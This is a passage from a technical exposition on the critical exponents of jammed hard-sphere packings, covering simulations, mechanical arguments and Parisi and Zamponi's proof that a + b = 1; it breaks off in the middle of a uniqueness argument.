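To see how weak springs change this, imagine cutting a small fraction q of the contacts, choosing the weakest. In a packing with barely enough contacts to be rigid, this produces a number of floppy modes proportional to q. Now restore the contacts. The same motions stretch only the restored springs, which carry forces below a limit proportional to q^(1/(1+θ)). Their stiffness is therefore smaller than the typical stiffness by a factor of q^(2/(1+θ)). Since a motion spread over the whole packing stretches only a fraction q of the springs, its energy is smaller still, by another factor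 of q. In total, the energy is reduced by

q · q^(2/(1+θ)) = q^((3+θ)/(1+θ)).

The packing resists these motions only weakly, and pressure reduces that resistance. Balls pressed together tend to slip sideways past each other, which lowers the energy of a motion by an amount proportional to the typical force. This amount is proportional to ε when measured relative to the typical stiffness. A packing just below jamming has a small surplus of effective contacts, and q can't be smaller than this surplus, because cutting fewer contacts wouldn't free any motion. The softest motions have q close to the surplus. If they are only just stable, q^((3+θ)/(1+θ)) is proportional to ε, so q is proportional to ε^((1+θ)/(3+θ)).

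It remains to add up the vibrations. There are about q soft motions per ball, and the mean square size of each is inversely proportional to q times the stiffness of the weak springs. The two factors of q cancel, so the mean square displacement is inversely proportional to the stiffness of the weak springs alone. It is therefore proportional to

ε² · q^(−2/(1+θ)) = ε^(2 − 2/(3+θ)).

Because ε is proportional to 1/p, the displacement shrinks as p^(−κ), where

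κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ).

A crystal would have the value 2, and the soft motions produce the correction. DeGiuli and colleagues found the same exponent with a different approximation, effective medium theory, which replaces the disordered network with a regular lattice of suitably chosen springs. They also showed that cutting buckling contacts as well does not lower the energy further, so θ is again the exponent of the extended contacts.

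As in Wyart's argument, the inequality follows from stability, and the equality requires an assumption. Here the assumption is that vibrating packings are barely stable, which earlier simulations support. The derivation also treats the vibrations as those of ordinary springs and assumes the soft motions are extended.

The κ relation is a less impressive prediction than the one for α. Wyart published the inequality for α before the CKPUZ exponents existed, but DeGiuli and colleagues already knew from the CKPUZ preprint that κ = 1.41574. They were trying to find out why an older version of their own argument, which ignored differences in contact strength, had given 1.5. Still, the correction has a clear physical cause and no adjustable constant, so tuning it to five decimals would have been difficult.

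### The same relations from a + b = 1

To compare these results with the theory, one needs only the formulas α = a/b, θ = (c − a)/(b − c) and κ = 1 + c, together with b = (1 + c)/2. The last formula implies that 2b − c = 1 and b − c = 1 − b, so

2 + θ = (2b − c − a)/(b − c) = (1 − a)/(1 − b).

Wyart's relation α = 1/(2 + θ) then reads a/b = (1 − b)/(1 − a), or

a(1 − a) = b(1 − b).

Two numbers satisfy this only if they are equal or add up to 1. In the theory a is smaller than b, so a + b = 1.

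For κ, adding 1 to the expression for 2 + θ gives 3 + θ = (2 − a − b)/(1 − b), and κ = 1 + c is the same as 2b. The relation κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ) becomes

1 − b = (1 − b)/(2 − a − b),

so 2 − a − b must equal 1, and again a + b = 1.

Every step also works in reverse, so within the theory each mechanical relation is equivalent to the identity a + b = 1, and proving the identity proves both. The published exponents satisfy both relations, since 1/2.42311 is 0.41269, the value of α, and 2 − 2/3.42311 is 1.41574, the value of κ. Eliminating θ from the two relations gives a third, κ = 2/(1 + α), and 2/1.41269 is also 1.41574.

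The mechanical argument could not replace a proof. It relies on estimates of how quantities grow with the size of the packing and assumes equality where stability gives only an inequality, and J and p₁ do not appear in it.

It also left a puzzle, because θ is 0.42311 in infinite dimension, while the best measurements in two and three dimensions gave a force exponent of about 0.17 or 0.18. DeGiuli and colleagues repeated the measurement in three dimensions with up to 8,000 soft spheres of two sizes, and again found 0.17 ± 0.02. They suggested that buckling contacts dominate the weak forces in low dimensions and disappear in high ones, where each ball has too many neighbours for nearly all its strong contacts to lie in one plane.

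### Packings in two to ten dimensions

The first systematic measurements across dimensions came before this explanation. In *Universal microstructure and mechanical stability of jammed packings* (2012), Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues simulated at least 8,000 identical spheres in each dimension from three to ten. They prepared some packings by swelling moving hard spheres until they jammed, and others by minimizing the energy of soft, overlapping spheres.

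The density at jamming varied with the procedure, by an amount that grew from about 2 per cent in three dimensions to nearly 10 per cent in eleven. The gap exponent α hardly changed, at 0.42 ± 0.02 for the hard spheres and 0.39 ± 0.01 for the soft ones. The force exponent θ did depend on the procedure, at 0.28 ± 0.03 for the hard spheres and 0.42 ± 0.02 for the soft ones. Both pairs of values slightly violated Wyart's inequality. For the hard spheres, 1/(2 + θ) is 0.44, a little more than the measured α.

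The same four physicists studied the problem again in 2014 with much stricter methods. They made about 100 packings in each of three and four dimensions, starting from 16,384 spheres, and 100 in two dimensions from 4,096 disks of two sizes. A smaller set covered dimensions five to eight. They minimized the energy with twice the usual number of digits, removed the rattlers, and kept only the packings with exactly (N − 1)d + 1 contacts. In these packings, the positions alone determined the forces, so the physicists could calculate even very weak forces accurately.

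Charbonneau and colleagues used a simple geometrical rule to separate out the buckling contacts. A ball needs at least d + 1 contacts to be held in place, and with exactly that number it is most likely to have d strong contacts nearly in a plane and one weak one. They therefore put all forces on balls with d + 1 contacts in one group and the remaining forces in another. The rule does not use the predicted exponents, so it does not assume the result being tested.

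When all the forces were analyzed together, the exponent appeared to increase with dimension. When the forces on balls with d + 1 contacts were separated from the rest, each group followed its own power law, with the same exponent in two, three and four dimensions. The exponent for balls with d + 1 contacts agreed with θℓ = 0.17462, which is 1 − 2α for the theoretical α, and the exponent for the other forces agreed with θ = 0.42311. In three dimensions, packings of 1,024 and 16,384 spheres gave the same result.

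The share of balls with only d + 1 contacts fell exponentially as the dimension increased, which explains why buckling does not appear in the theory. It also explains why earlier measurements of θ were so confusing. In low dimensions, the forces that a simulation can resolve are a mixture of the two kinds, and fitting a single power law to the mixture gives an exponent between those of the two kinds.

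This is the best evidence that the force exponents in two and three dimensions have their infinite-dimensional values. The data follow lines with the predicted slopes, though this is a weaker result than an independent measurement of the slopes to several digits. At most phase transitions, fluctuations over long distances change the exponents in low dimensions, and Charbonneau and colleagues say it is still an open question why that doesn't happen here.

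### Gaps, system size and a rival value

Gaps are harder to measure than forces because they are more sensitive to the size of the packing. In the simulations of Lerner and colleagues, the power law for gaps broke down below a certain gap, which was smaller in larger packings, whereas the distribution of forces did not depend systematically on size. *Finite size effects in the microscopic critical properties of jammed configurations* (2020) examines size effects systematically in packings with several kinds of disorder. It reports a "striking contrast" between the effects of size on gaps and on the forces of extended contacts for identical spheres in three dimensions, but the other kinds of packing differed from these spheres in important ways. A measurement of α from packings of a single size can therefore be inaccurate even if its statistical error is small.

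The measured exponent also depends on how close the packing is to jamming. Wilken and coworkers had recently measured α ≈ 0.58 in two dimensions, about 40 per cent above the theoretical value. They used a model in which overlapping disks give each other random kicks until no overlaps are left, and concluded that such packings belong to a different class. *Glass and jamming transitions in a random organization model* (Galliano and Berthier, 2026) reports a repeat of the test with 32 packings of 5,000 disks. Galliano and Berthier reduced the kicks very slowly, to about ten million times smaller than those Wilken and coworkers had used. The gaps then followed a power law with the theoretical exponent, 0.41269, over about eight orders of magnitude.

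The earlier data covered only about one factor of ten. Over that range, the two exponents are easy to confuse because their predictions for the number of near-contacts differ by a factor of only 1.5. Over eight factors of ten, the predictions differ by a factor of more than 20. Galliano and Berthier conclude that the value of 0.58 came from measuring too far from the transition.

Their result is strong evidence for the value of α in two dimensions, and it comes from a model with no energy to minimize. But it cannot test α = 1/(2 + θ), because they did not measure θ. Measuring the weakest forces reliably requires a perfectly isostatic packing, and theirs were still missing about 7 of roughly 10,000 contacts. The two exponents have been easier to obtain together in soft spheres. Babu and Sastry (2022), in *Criticality and marginal stability of the shear jamming transition of frictionless soft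 spheres*, computed both for packings that jam when sheared (deformed sideways) and found them consistent with marginal stability.

### How closely measurements can test the identity

One can turn measured exponents into a value of a + b. Solving the formulas for α and θ, with b = (1 + c)/2, gives

a + b = (1 + α)(1 + θ)/(2 + θ − α).

The table applies this to the simulations that reported both exponents as numbers. The errors in the last column combine the errors in α and θ, treating them as independent.

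| Packings | α | θ | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard spheres, 2012, all contacts | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.03 |
| Soft spheres, 2012, all contacts | 0.39 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| Hard spheres, 2013, extended contacts only | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Theory, infinite dimension | 0.41269 | 0.42311 | 1.00000 |

The simulations fall 2 to 4 per cent short of the identity. This is not a serious conflict, because the force exponents from 2012 mix extended and buckling contacts, and Lerner and colleagues wrote that they needed larger packings for a better value of α. The formula is also much more sensitive to α, the exponent most affected by the limited size of the packings, than to θ. An error of 0.01 in α changes a + b by about 0.012, while the same error in θ changes it by only 0.002.

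Simulations of this kind can rule out a theory that is far off, such as the replica theory that Charbonneau and colleagues tested in 2012, which predicted θ = 0 and no power law for small gaps, but they can't distinguish a + b = 1 from a + b = 1.001. Even with a power law measured over eight orders of magnitude, matching the fifth decimal of the numerical solution would require knowing the number of near-contacts at the smallest gaps to within about 2 parts in 10,000. Because of random counting errors alone, that would take some 30 million pairs at those gaps.

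Experiments are further complicated by real grains, which are not perfectly round, deform, and can jam with fewer contacts than smooth balls need because of friction. Friction also leaves more forces than the positions alone can determine, so the packing is no longer isostatic. Wyart expected his argument to apply to such materials only over limited distances, and thought emulsions, whose droplets slide freely, were much closer to the ideal. Weak forces are also hard to detect. In 2012, Charbonneau and colleagues estimated that an experiment would have to measure forces as small as about 5 per cent of the average to see the power law. With θ = 0.42, only one or two contacts in a hundred carry less than that, so a layer of 1,000 disks would have a few dozen such contacts.

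The relation κ = 2/(1 + α) does not involve forces. DeGiuli and colleagues proposed testing their predictions in colloids, suspensions of tiny particles whose vibrations can be followed with a microscope. In their own simulation, they calculated the spectrum of vibrations for 4,096 disks at very high pressure, but did not measure κ directly. They found the predicted excess of slow vibrations, with an exponent close to the expected −0.17, and noted that larger simulations were needed. Measuring α to within 0.02 would let researchers predict κ to within about 0.02. That would be precise enough to tell 1.42 from the older prediction of 1.5, but far too imprecise to test whether the relation holds exactly.

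## The central step of the proof

Measurements and numerical solutions can't show that a + b is exactly 1, so this has to be derived from the equations for J and p₁. Parisi and Zamponi do so without solving either equation. They first turn the equation for J into one for f. The calculation needs only differentiation and integration by parts, but it has many terms, and nearly all of them have to cancel.

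### From J to f

The function f(t) = H(t) + (c/2)J″(t) falls from 1 on the touching side of the matching region to 0 on the separated side. The equation for J has (c/2)J″ on its left and −H on its right, so adding H to both sides gives

f = (cH − b)tJ′ + J + (c²/4)(J′)².

On either side of t = 0 the step function H is constant, so one can treat it as an ordinary number when differentiating. The first derivative is

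f′ = (cH − b)(J′ + tJ″) + J′ + (c²/2)J′J″.

Differentiating again and multiplying by c/2 gives

(c/2)f″ = (c/2)(cH − b)(2J″ + tJ‴) + (c/2)J″ + (c³/4)[(J″)² + J′J‴].

The aim is an equation for f alone, so J″ and J‴ have to go. By the definition of f, (c/2)J″ equals f − H, and (c/2)J‴ equals f′, because H does not change on either side. With these substitutions the equation becomes

(c/2)f″ = (2cH − 2b + 1)(f − H) + c(f − H)² + (cH − b)tf′ + (c²/2)J′f′.

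Now use b = (1 + c)/2, which makes −2b + 1 equal to −c. The terms without f′ then share a factor c(f − H):

c(2H − 1)(f − H) + c(f − H)² = c(f − H)(f + H − 1) = c(f² − f + H − H²).

H is always 0 or 1, and both numbers equal their own square. So H² = H, the step function drops out of these terms, and what remains is −c·f(1 − f). The complete equation is

(c/2)f″ = −c·f(1 − f) − (b − cH)tf′ + (c²/2)J′f′.

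H survives only in the term with tf′, where it does no harm, because t is zero at the point where H jumps.

This derivation treated the two sides of t = 0 separately, so one has to check that f and its first two derivatives are continuous there. As before, the jump in J″ (of size 2/c) cancels the jump in H, so f is continuous. For f′, differentiating the equation for J on each side gives a jump of −cJ′(0) from the term with H and +cJ′(0) from the jump in J″, which also cancel. Nothing else in the equation for f jumps, so f″ is also continuous and the equation holds for all t.

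### Learning about a function without solving for it

Integration by parts moves a derivative from one factor in an integral to the other and changes the sign. It also produces boundary terms, which vanish if the functions decay fast enough at both ends.

The bell curve p(t) = e^(−t²/2) shows what one can do with this. Suppose one knows only that it satisfies the equation

p″ + (tp)′ = 0.

Multiply the equation by some function ξ(t) and integrate over all t. Two integrations by parts move both derivatives from p″ to ξ, and one more moves the derivative from tp to ξ. The result is

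∫ p·(ξ″ − tξ′) dt = 0.

This is true for every function ξ that does not grow too fast, so we can choose a convenient one. Mathematicians call ξ a test function. With ξ = t², the equation becomes ∫ p·(2 − 2t²) dt = 0, so the average of t² is 1. This gives the variance of the bell curve without using the formula for p. With ξ = t⁴, we find that the average of t⁴ is 3, and with ξ = t, we learn only that the average of t is zero. Every choice gives a correct relation, but most are of no use for the problem at hand.

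The equation for p₁ has more terms, but the procedure is the same. Multiply it by ξ, integrate, and move every derivative off p₁:

- (c/2)p₁″ turns into p₁ times (c/2)ξ″.
- (a − cH)p₁ contains no derivative and turns into p₁ times (a − cH)ξ.
- (b − cH)tp₁′ turns into p₁ times −(b − cH)(ξ + tξ′).
- −(c²/2)(J′p₁)′ turns into p₁ times (c²/2)J′ξ′.

Differentiating the product (b − cH)t causes no trouble at t = 0, again because t vanishes where H jumps. Now bring everything to one side and collect the terms proportional to ξ itself. Their coefficient is −(a − cH) + (b − cH), which is just b − a, so H cancels here as well. What remains is

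∫ p₁·[(c/2)ξ″ + (b − cH)tξ′ − (c²/2)J′ξ′ + (b − a)ξ] dt = 0.

For this to hold, the boundary terms must vanish. Parisi and Zamponi use test functions that decay like a bell curve. Far out, 1 − f shrinks roughly as e^(−0.70t²) on the touching side, and f shrinks roughly as e^(−1.70t²) on the separated side. The coefficients 0.70 and 1.70 are (b − c)/c and b/c. On the touching side p₁ grows only as |t|^0.42, and on the separated side it falls, so its product with such a test function vanishes at both ends.

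The condition that determines a is needed here because it removes the faster-growing part of p₁. That part grows like the reciprocal of a bell curve, with the same coefficient in the exponent as the decay of f or 1 − f. If it were present, the two exponentials would cancel in the product, and the boundary terms might not vanish.

### Two cancellations

Parisi and Zamponi choose the test function ξ = f(1 − f). It is zero for pairs of spheres deep on either side of the matching region and largest, at 1/4, where f is one half. Its derivatives are

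ξ′ = (1 − 2f)f′ and ξ″ = (1 − 2f)f″ − 2(f′)².

The integral contains (c/2)ξ″, and therefore (1 − 2f) times (c/2)f″. Replacing (c/2)f″ with the right-hand side of the equation for f gives

(c/2)ξ″ = (1 − 2f)·[−c·f(1 − f) − (b − cH)tf′ + (c²/2)J′f′] − c(f′)².

The table sorts everything inside the square brackets of the integral by type.

| Type of term | From (c/2)ξ″ | From the other terms | Sum |
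|---|---|---|---|
| J′f′ | +(c²/2)(1 − 2f)J′f′ | −(c²/2)(1 − 2f)J′f′ | 0 |
| tf′ | −(b − cH)(1 − 2f)tf′ | +(b − cH)(1 − 2f)tf′ | 0 |
| f(1 − f) | −c(1 − 2f)f(1 − f) | (b − a)f(1 − f) | (b − a − c)f(1 − f) + 2cf²(1 − f) |
| (f′)² | −c(f′)² | none | −c(f′)² |

The terms that cancel are the only ones that contain J′, t or the step function. The surviving terms contain nothing but f and f′, and each of them corresponds to an integral with a name. N and D are the integrals of p₁f²(1 − f) and p₁(f′)² that appear in the condition for marginal stability. The new one is

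K = ∫ p₁f(1 − f) dt.

The integral relation now reads (b − a − c)K + 2cN − cD = 0. Because b = (1 + c)/2, b − c is the same as 1 − b, and so

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K.

The last step is to insert D = 2N, the form that marginal stability takes in the matching region. The left-hand side is then zero, so

(1 − a − b)K = 0.

A separate argument shows that K is positive, so a + b = 1. The numerical values from 2014 satisfy the equivalent relation b − a = c, since 0.70787 − 0.29213 = 0.41574.

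The relation between D − 2N and 1 − a − b also explains why marginal stability picks the one point on the curve a(c) where a + b = 1. Its derivation did not use marginal stability, so it holds for every c between 0 and 1, with a = a(c). As long as K is positive, D − 2N and 1 − a − b have the same sign, and one is zero only when the other is. CKPUZ found c by searching for the point where D = 2N, but searching for the point where a + b = 1 would have given the same c.

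It also explains the result of an unpublished check in which Parisi and Zamponi used a solution for p₁ that changes sign once. The algebra requires p₁ to satisfy its equation and have the right power laws at both ends, but not to be positive. The solution with a sign change has its own value of a and its own integrals K, N and D, and the relation holds for them too. If D = 2N, then a + b must again equal 1, unless K is zero for that solution. Parisi and Zamponi think this is unlikely, but their proof that K is nonzero covers only the positive p₁.

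### Why the terms cancel

Parisi and Zamponi describe the cancellations as "non-trivial but explicit", and in the line-by-line calculation they look like luck. They look less surprising if one gives a name to the combination of derivatives that keeps appearing. For any function ξ(t), define

Lξ = (c/2)ξ″ + [(b − cH)t − (c²/2)J′]ξ′.

L is an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. Moving the f′ terms in the equation for f to the left turns that equation into

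Lf = −c·f(1 − f),

and the relation for p₁ becomes

∫ p₁·[Lξ + (b − a)ξ] dt = 0.

The same operator appears in both. Now suppose that ξ is some function of f, say ξ = φ(f). The ordinary chain rule gives

Lφ(f) = φ′(f)·Lf + (c/2)φ″(f)·(f′)².

All the terms with J′, t and H are inside Lf, which equals −c·f(1 − f) by the equation for f. The terms with J′f′ and tf′ therefore disappear for any φ, not just for f(1 − f).

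That moves the question back a step: why does one operator govern both f and p₁? The answer is in how Charbonneau and colleagues obtained the equation for P̂ in the first place. They were looking for a stationary point of the entropy, which depends on the rescaled logarithm from which they later subtracted a parabola to get ĵ. Call this logarithm ψ(y, h). It can't vary freely, because it has to obey its own flow equation,

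∂ψ/∂y = (γ̇/2y)·[ψ″ + y(ψ′)²].

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to multiply it by an unknown factor, called a Lagrange multiplier, at every y and h, add the result to the entropy, and then vary everything freely. In this theory, the multiplier is P̂, apart from a factor of e^h and some constants. Requiring that a small change in ψ leave the total unchanged gives the flow equation for P̂. Deriving that equation involves integrating by parts to move the derivatives from the small change onto P̂, and Parisi and Zamponi move them back.

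More precisely, a small change δ in ψ obeys

∂δ/∂y = (γ̇/2y)δ″ + γ̇ψ′δ′.

The slope ψ′ obeys the same equation, because shifting ψ slightly sideways in h gives another solution, and the difference between the shifted and original functions is proportional to ψ′. The function F = −γψ″ involves one more derivative and obeys the same equation with an additional term, (γ̇/γ)·F(1 − F). In the matching region, F becomes f, and the additional term produces −c·f(1 − f).

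This also explains why the step function had to drop out. The flow equation for ψ does not contain it. H entered that equation when Charbonneau and colleagues subtracted the parabola, which exists only for negative h, because the function that remains is easier to handle numerically. Since f comes from the curvature of ψ with the parabola left in, the H that the subtraction brought in has to disappear again. (The rule that hard spheres can't overlap still has its effect, through the value of ψ at the innermost level.)

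### Why f(1 − f) is the right test function

With ξ = φ(f), the relation for p₁ becomes

∫ p₁·[(c/2)φ″(f)·(f′)² − cφ′(f)·f(1 − f) + (b − a)φ(f)] dt = 0.

There is one such relation for every φ, and nearly all of them contain unknown integrals. For example, φ = f²(1 − f) has second derivative 2 − 6f, so its relation contains the integral of p₁f(f′)², which marginal stability does not determine. The only integral with (f′)² that marginal stability determines is D, in which (f′)² has no further factor of f. Using D requires φ″ to be constant, so φ can be at most quadratic in f.

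The integral of p₁ξ must be finite, which forces φ to be zero at both 0 and 1. If φ(1) were not zero, ξ would approach a nonzero constant on the touching side, where p₁ grows without limit, and the integral would be infinite. This rules out the simplest choice, ξ = f. On the separated side, p₁ falls only as t^(−0.41), too slowly for its integral to be finite, so φ(0) must also be zero. Since φ is quadratic, it must be a multiple of f(1 − f).

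So only one function of f, up to a constant factor, turns D = 2N into a relation between the exponents. This is easier to see once one has the operator L and has decided to try functions of f.

### An indirect argument from 2017

Franz, Parisi, Zamponi and two other physicists had already made another theoretical argument about the identity in *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017). They studied the perceptron, a model from the theory of neural networks. In their version, a point on a very high-dimensional sphere has to satisfy many random inequalities. Each inequality has a gap h, which is positive if the point satisfies it and negative if not. As one adds inequalities, the set of solutions shrinks until none are left, and this threshold corresponds to jamming. In problems whose solutions split into separate clusters,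 the exponents at the threshold are the same as for hard spheres.

Franz and colleagues compared the theory on the two sides of the threshold instead of giving a proof directly from the equations, which they wrote "must be possible" in principle.

Beyond the threshold, no point satisfies every inequality, just as soft spheres compressed past jamming must press into each other. At a low temperature T, the system vibrates around the point that violates the inequalities least. Two copies of the system vibrating around this point have an overlap of 1 − χT, where χ measures how easily the system gives way and goes to infinity at the threshold. When χ is large but finite, the hierarchy follows the jamming solution only up to some level y*, and follows a different, smoother solution at deeper levels.

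The exponents come from joining the two solutions at y*. In the notation of the 2014 theory, the solutions agree near h = 0 only if χ grows as y*^(b − a). The pressure, which is the average amount by which the point violates the inequalities, gives a separate condition. Franz and colleagues show that the pressure falls as 1/χ² near the threshold. The distribution of negative gaps gives a pressure proportional to 1/(χ·y*^c), so χ must also grow as y*^c. The two growth rates match only if b − a = c, which is the identity.

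Franz and colleagues call this "an independent proof". It is a scaling argument that assumes the two solutions meet at a single level and that each keeps its form up to that point. It also needs the theory on the far side of the transition, which the equations for J and p₁ do not describe. Still, the identity had more than numerical and mechanical support before 2026. Parisi and Zamponi don't cite this argument in their paper on the proof.

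The equations in the 2017 paper are also better suited to the proof than the ones for J. Franz and colleagues did not subtract a parabola. They worked with a rescaled slope, here called u(t), which approaches t on the violated side and 0 on the satisfied side. With r = c/(1 + c), and with t measured in slightly different units, it obeys

u″ = u − tu′ − 2r·u(1 − u′).

There is no step function in this equation. The derivative u′ is f, and differentiating once gives the equation for f:

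f″ = −2r·f(1 − f) − tf′ + 2r·uf′.

This form requires neither H² = H nor a check of the jumps at t = 0. The remaining steps, with ξ = f(1 − f), are unchanged and give the same identity.

### A shorter derivation

One can also derive b − a = c from the flow equations, before making any approximation for the matching region. The derivation below is not in Parisi and Zamponi's paper, but it uses only equations printed there.

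Write Q for e^h·P̂. The flow equation for P̂ then becomes

∂Q/∂y = −(γ̇/2y)Q″ + γ̇(ψ′Q)′,

and F obeys

∂F/∂y = (γ̇/2y)F″ + γ̇ψ′F′ + (γ̇/γ)F(1 − F).

Consider the integral of QF over all h and ask how it changes with y. By the product rule, its derivative is the integral of (∂Q/∂y)F + Q(∂F/∂y). Integration by parts turns the integral of Q″F into that of QF″, and the integral of (ψ′Q)′F into minus that of Qψ′F′. The boundary terms vanish because Q dies away for large negative h, and F dies away for large positive h. The terms for spreading and drift then cancel, just as they did in the proof, and only the last term in the equation for F is left:

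d/dy ∫ QF dh = (γ̇/γ) ∫ Q·F(1 − F) dh.

The integral on the right deserves its own symbol:

M(y) = ∫ Q·F(1 − F) dh.

M is roughly the number of pairs that are not yet clearly touching or clearly separated at level y. The other pairs contribute almost nothing to it.

Marginal stability keeps (φ̂/2)·∫ QF² dh equal to 1 at every level, so the integral of QF² is constant. M is the integral of QF minus the integral of QF², so the two have different roles here: the integral of QF supplies the whole change in M, and the integral of QF² supplies none. The result is

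dM/dy = (γ̇/γ)·M.

M changes by the same percentage as γ at every step in y, so M is proportional to γ. This proportionality is exact in the fullRSB solution and holds wherever γ varies continuously, including far from the matching region.

To get the exponents, look at large y. There γ falls as y^(−c). Only the matching region contributes to M, and in that region Q has a height proportional to y^a and a width proportional to y^(−b). Changing the variable from h to t gives

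M = √γ∞ · y^(a − b) · K,

with the same K as before. If K is not zero, M falls as y^(a − b). Since M and γ must fall at the same rate, a − b = −c. Together with 2b − c = 1 this gives

a + b = 2b − c = 1.

Using the 2014 values, when y grows tenfold, the height of the matching region grows by a factor of 10^0.29213, or 1.96, and its width shrinks by a factor of 10^0.70787, or 5.10. The number of undecided pairs therefore falls by a factor of 2.60. Over the same range, γ falls by a factor of 10^0.41574, which is also 2.60.

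This derivation also shows the role of each part of the test function f(1 − f). The part −f² brings in marginal stability, because D = 2N means that the integral of QF² doesn't change with y. The part f makes the function vanish on the touching side. This part is linear in f, so its second derivative with respect to f is zero and it adds nothing to the terms with (f′)².

There is an even quicker way to see that M is proportional to γ, using a formula from the 2014 paper. When Charbonneau and colleagues varied the entropy with respect to the distances between copies, they obtained a condition on γ that one can write in the present notation as

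1/γ = (φ̂/2γ)·∫ QF dh − C,

where C is a number that does not depend on y. Multiplying by γ gives (φ̂/2)·∫ QF dh = 1 + Cγ. Subtracting the condition for marginal stability, (φ̂/2)·∫ QF² dh = 1, leaves

(φ̂/2)·M = Cγ.

This argument needs no integration by parts beyond what Charbonneau and colleagues had already done. Their paper also contains both of the equations that the argument combines, and the scaling forms that turn the result into b − a = c. Like the published proof, the argument gives this identity only if K is not zero. If K were zero, the leading contribution to M would also be zero, and we could no longer use a and b to find how fast M falls.

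## Showing that the remaining integral is not zero

The equation (1 − a − b)K = 0 implies that a + b = 1 only if K is not zero, since any a and b satisfy it when K is zero. K is the integral of p₁f(1 − f), where f(1 − f) is positive if f is between 0 and 1 and negative if f is outside that range. If f took values both inside and outside the range, the positive and negative contributions to the integral might cancel.

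If f stays between 0 and 1 and p₁ is positive, the integrand is never negative, so contributions to the integral can't cancel. Since f is continuous and falls from 1 to 0, it must take the values in between, where the integrand is positive. The integral K is therefore positive.

Nobody had much reason to doubt that the integral is nonzero, because f stays strictly between 0 and 1 in the numerical solutions. Proving it adds rigour but no new physics. Still, Parisi and Zamponi call this the "only tricky point", and their argument is less elementary than the rest of the proof.

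### Why p₁ is positive everywhere

p₁ is a probability density, so it can't be negative, but it could be zero in places. If it were zero throughout the region where f decreases, K would be zero too.

Suppose that p₁ is zero at some point t*. Since p₁ is never negative, t* is a minimum, so the slope there is also zero. The equation for p₁ is linear and contains no derivative higher than the second, so the value and slope at one point determine the solution everywhere. If both are zero, p₁ is zero for all t. But this contradicts the power laws that p₁ follows at each end, so p₁ is never zero.

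This reasoning also holds at t = 0, the only point where it might fail, because the step function H jumps there. The jump in J″ compensates for the jump in H, as it did for f, so p₁″ is continuous.

### A peak above 1 and a dip below 0

The upper bound on f follows directly from its equation. Since f tends to 1 at one end and 0 at the other, it could exceed 1 only by having a highest point somewhere in between. At that point f′ is zero, so every term with f′ drops out of the equation for f, leaving

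f″ = −2f(1 − f).

If the peak had a height of 1.1, f″ there would be +0.22, but the second derivative can't be positive at a maximum. The same contradiction arises for any height above 1, so f never exceeds 1.

The mirror image of this argument does not give the lower bound. At a lowest point where f = −0.1, the formula again gives f″ = +0.22. A positive second derivative is consistent with a minimum, so there is no contradiction.

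The symmetry breaks because the spreading and growth effects in the equation for f can balance in a dip below 0 but not at a peak above 1. The f″ term represents spreading, which lowers peaks and fills in dips. The f(1 − f) term represents growth, and it is negative both above 1 and below 0, so it lowers f in both places. At a peak above 1, both effects therefore push f down, while in a dip below 0, spreading pushes f up and the growth term pushes it down.

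According to Parisi and Zamponi, such dips do occur. They write that the equation for J has a discrete family of solutions, which they number by how many times f changes sign, and that f is negative somewhere in all but the first. If so, the equation isn't enough to identify the physical solution, so they select it by going back to the flow equations from which the equation for J came.

### An equation from population genetics

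The function F(y, h) = H(h) − γĵ″ extends f to every level y of the hierarchy and every gap h. Its flow equation is easiest to interpret if one starts at the innermost level, y = 1/m, and moves outwards. The variable τ = 1/m − y then increases from zero and plays the part of time. Written with τ, the equation is

∂F/∂τ = (|γ̇|/2y)F″ + |γ̇|(ĵ′ − hH/γ)F′ + (|γ̇|/γ)F(1 − F).

This is a Fisher–KPP equation with an added drift. Ronald Fisher introduced the equation without drift in 1937 to describe how an advantageous gene spreads through a population. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ivan Petrovsky and Nikolai Piskunov (KPP) studied a more general version in the same year.

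In Fisher's problem, h is a position on a line, such as a coast, and F is the fraction of the population there that carries the gene. The carriers wander, which gives the term with F″. Natural selection gives the term with F(1 − F). Selection increases the fraction fastest where half the population has the gene, and has no effect where everybody or nobody does. The term with F′ would describe a current that carries the population along the coast.

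For hard spheres, the matching region is the front, where F falls from 1 to 0. At large y, where γ falls as y^(−c), the growth term alone would multiply a small F by 10^c, or 2.6, each time y decreases by a factor of 10. Growth and wandering together drive the front forward at a steady speed in Fisher's problem, but in the jamming problem the drift on the touching side opposes this motion, so the front stays near h = 0 and widens as y decreases.

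### Why F cannot leave the range from 0 to 1

At jamming, ĵ is zero at the innermost level, so F starts out equal to the step function and takes only the values 0 and 1.

To become negative later, F would first have to fall to 0 at some value of h. This would be the lowest point of the curve, so F′ would be zero and F″ would be zero or positive. The drift term would vanish because F′ is zero, and the growth term would vanish because F(1 − F) is zero. Only the spreading term would remain, and it can't reduce F when F″ is zero or positive. F therefore isn't falling when it reaches 0, so it can't become negative.

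The same reasoning works at the other limit. If F touches 1 from below, it does so at a highest point, where the drift and growth terms again vanish and spreading can't raise F further. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a maximum principle. The result is obvious in the genetic version, because the fraction of carriers is always between 0 and 1.

The argument works for F but not for f because F has a starting point, where it has no dips below zero. The growth term can sustain an existing dip, but it is zero at F = 0, so it can't create one.

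Parisi and Zamponi only sketch this step and refer to textbooks for the rest. The first-touch argument has two gaps, both routine to repair for equations of this type. First, it shows only that F isn't falling when it touches 0, not that it is rising, and F is already at 0 or 1 at the outset. The usual remedy is to add to F a tiny amount that grows with τ, which makes the inequalities strict, and then let that amount shrink to zero. Second, one has to check that F keeps its limits of 1 and 0 at very large negative and positive h, because otherwise the first touch might happen infinitely far away.

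The proof assumes that, at large y, F approaches a limit f(t) in the matching region. Since F lies between 0 and 1, its limit satisfies 0 ≤ f ≤ 1. Together with p₁ being positive, this makes K positive, so a + b = 1.

### The lower bound from the equation for J alone

This detour seemed necessary because of a family of solutions that does not appear to exist. In 2014, Charbonneau and colleagues wrote that the equation for J has a unique solution for each value of c, and one can check this in a few lines.

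Suppose there were two solutions, J₁ and J₂, with the same boundary values, and call their difference δ. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the step function that stands by itself. The difference of the squares, (J₁′)² − (J₂′)², equals (J₁′ + J₂′)δ′. The result is

(c/2)δ″ = δ + terms that contain δ′.

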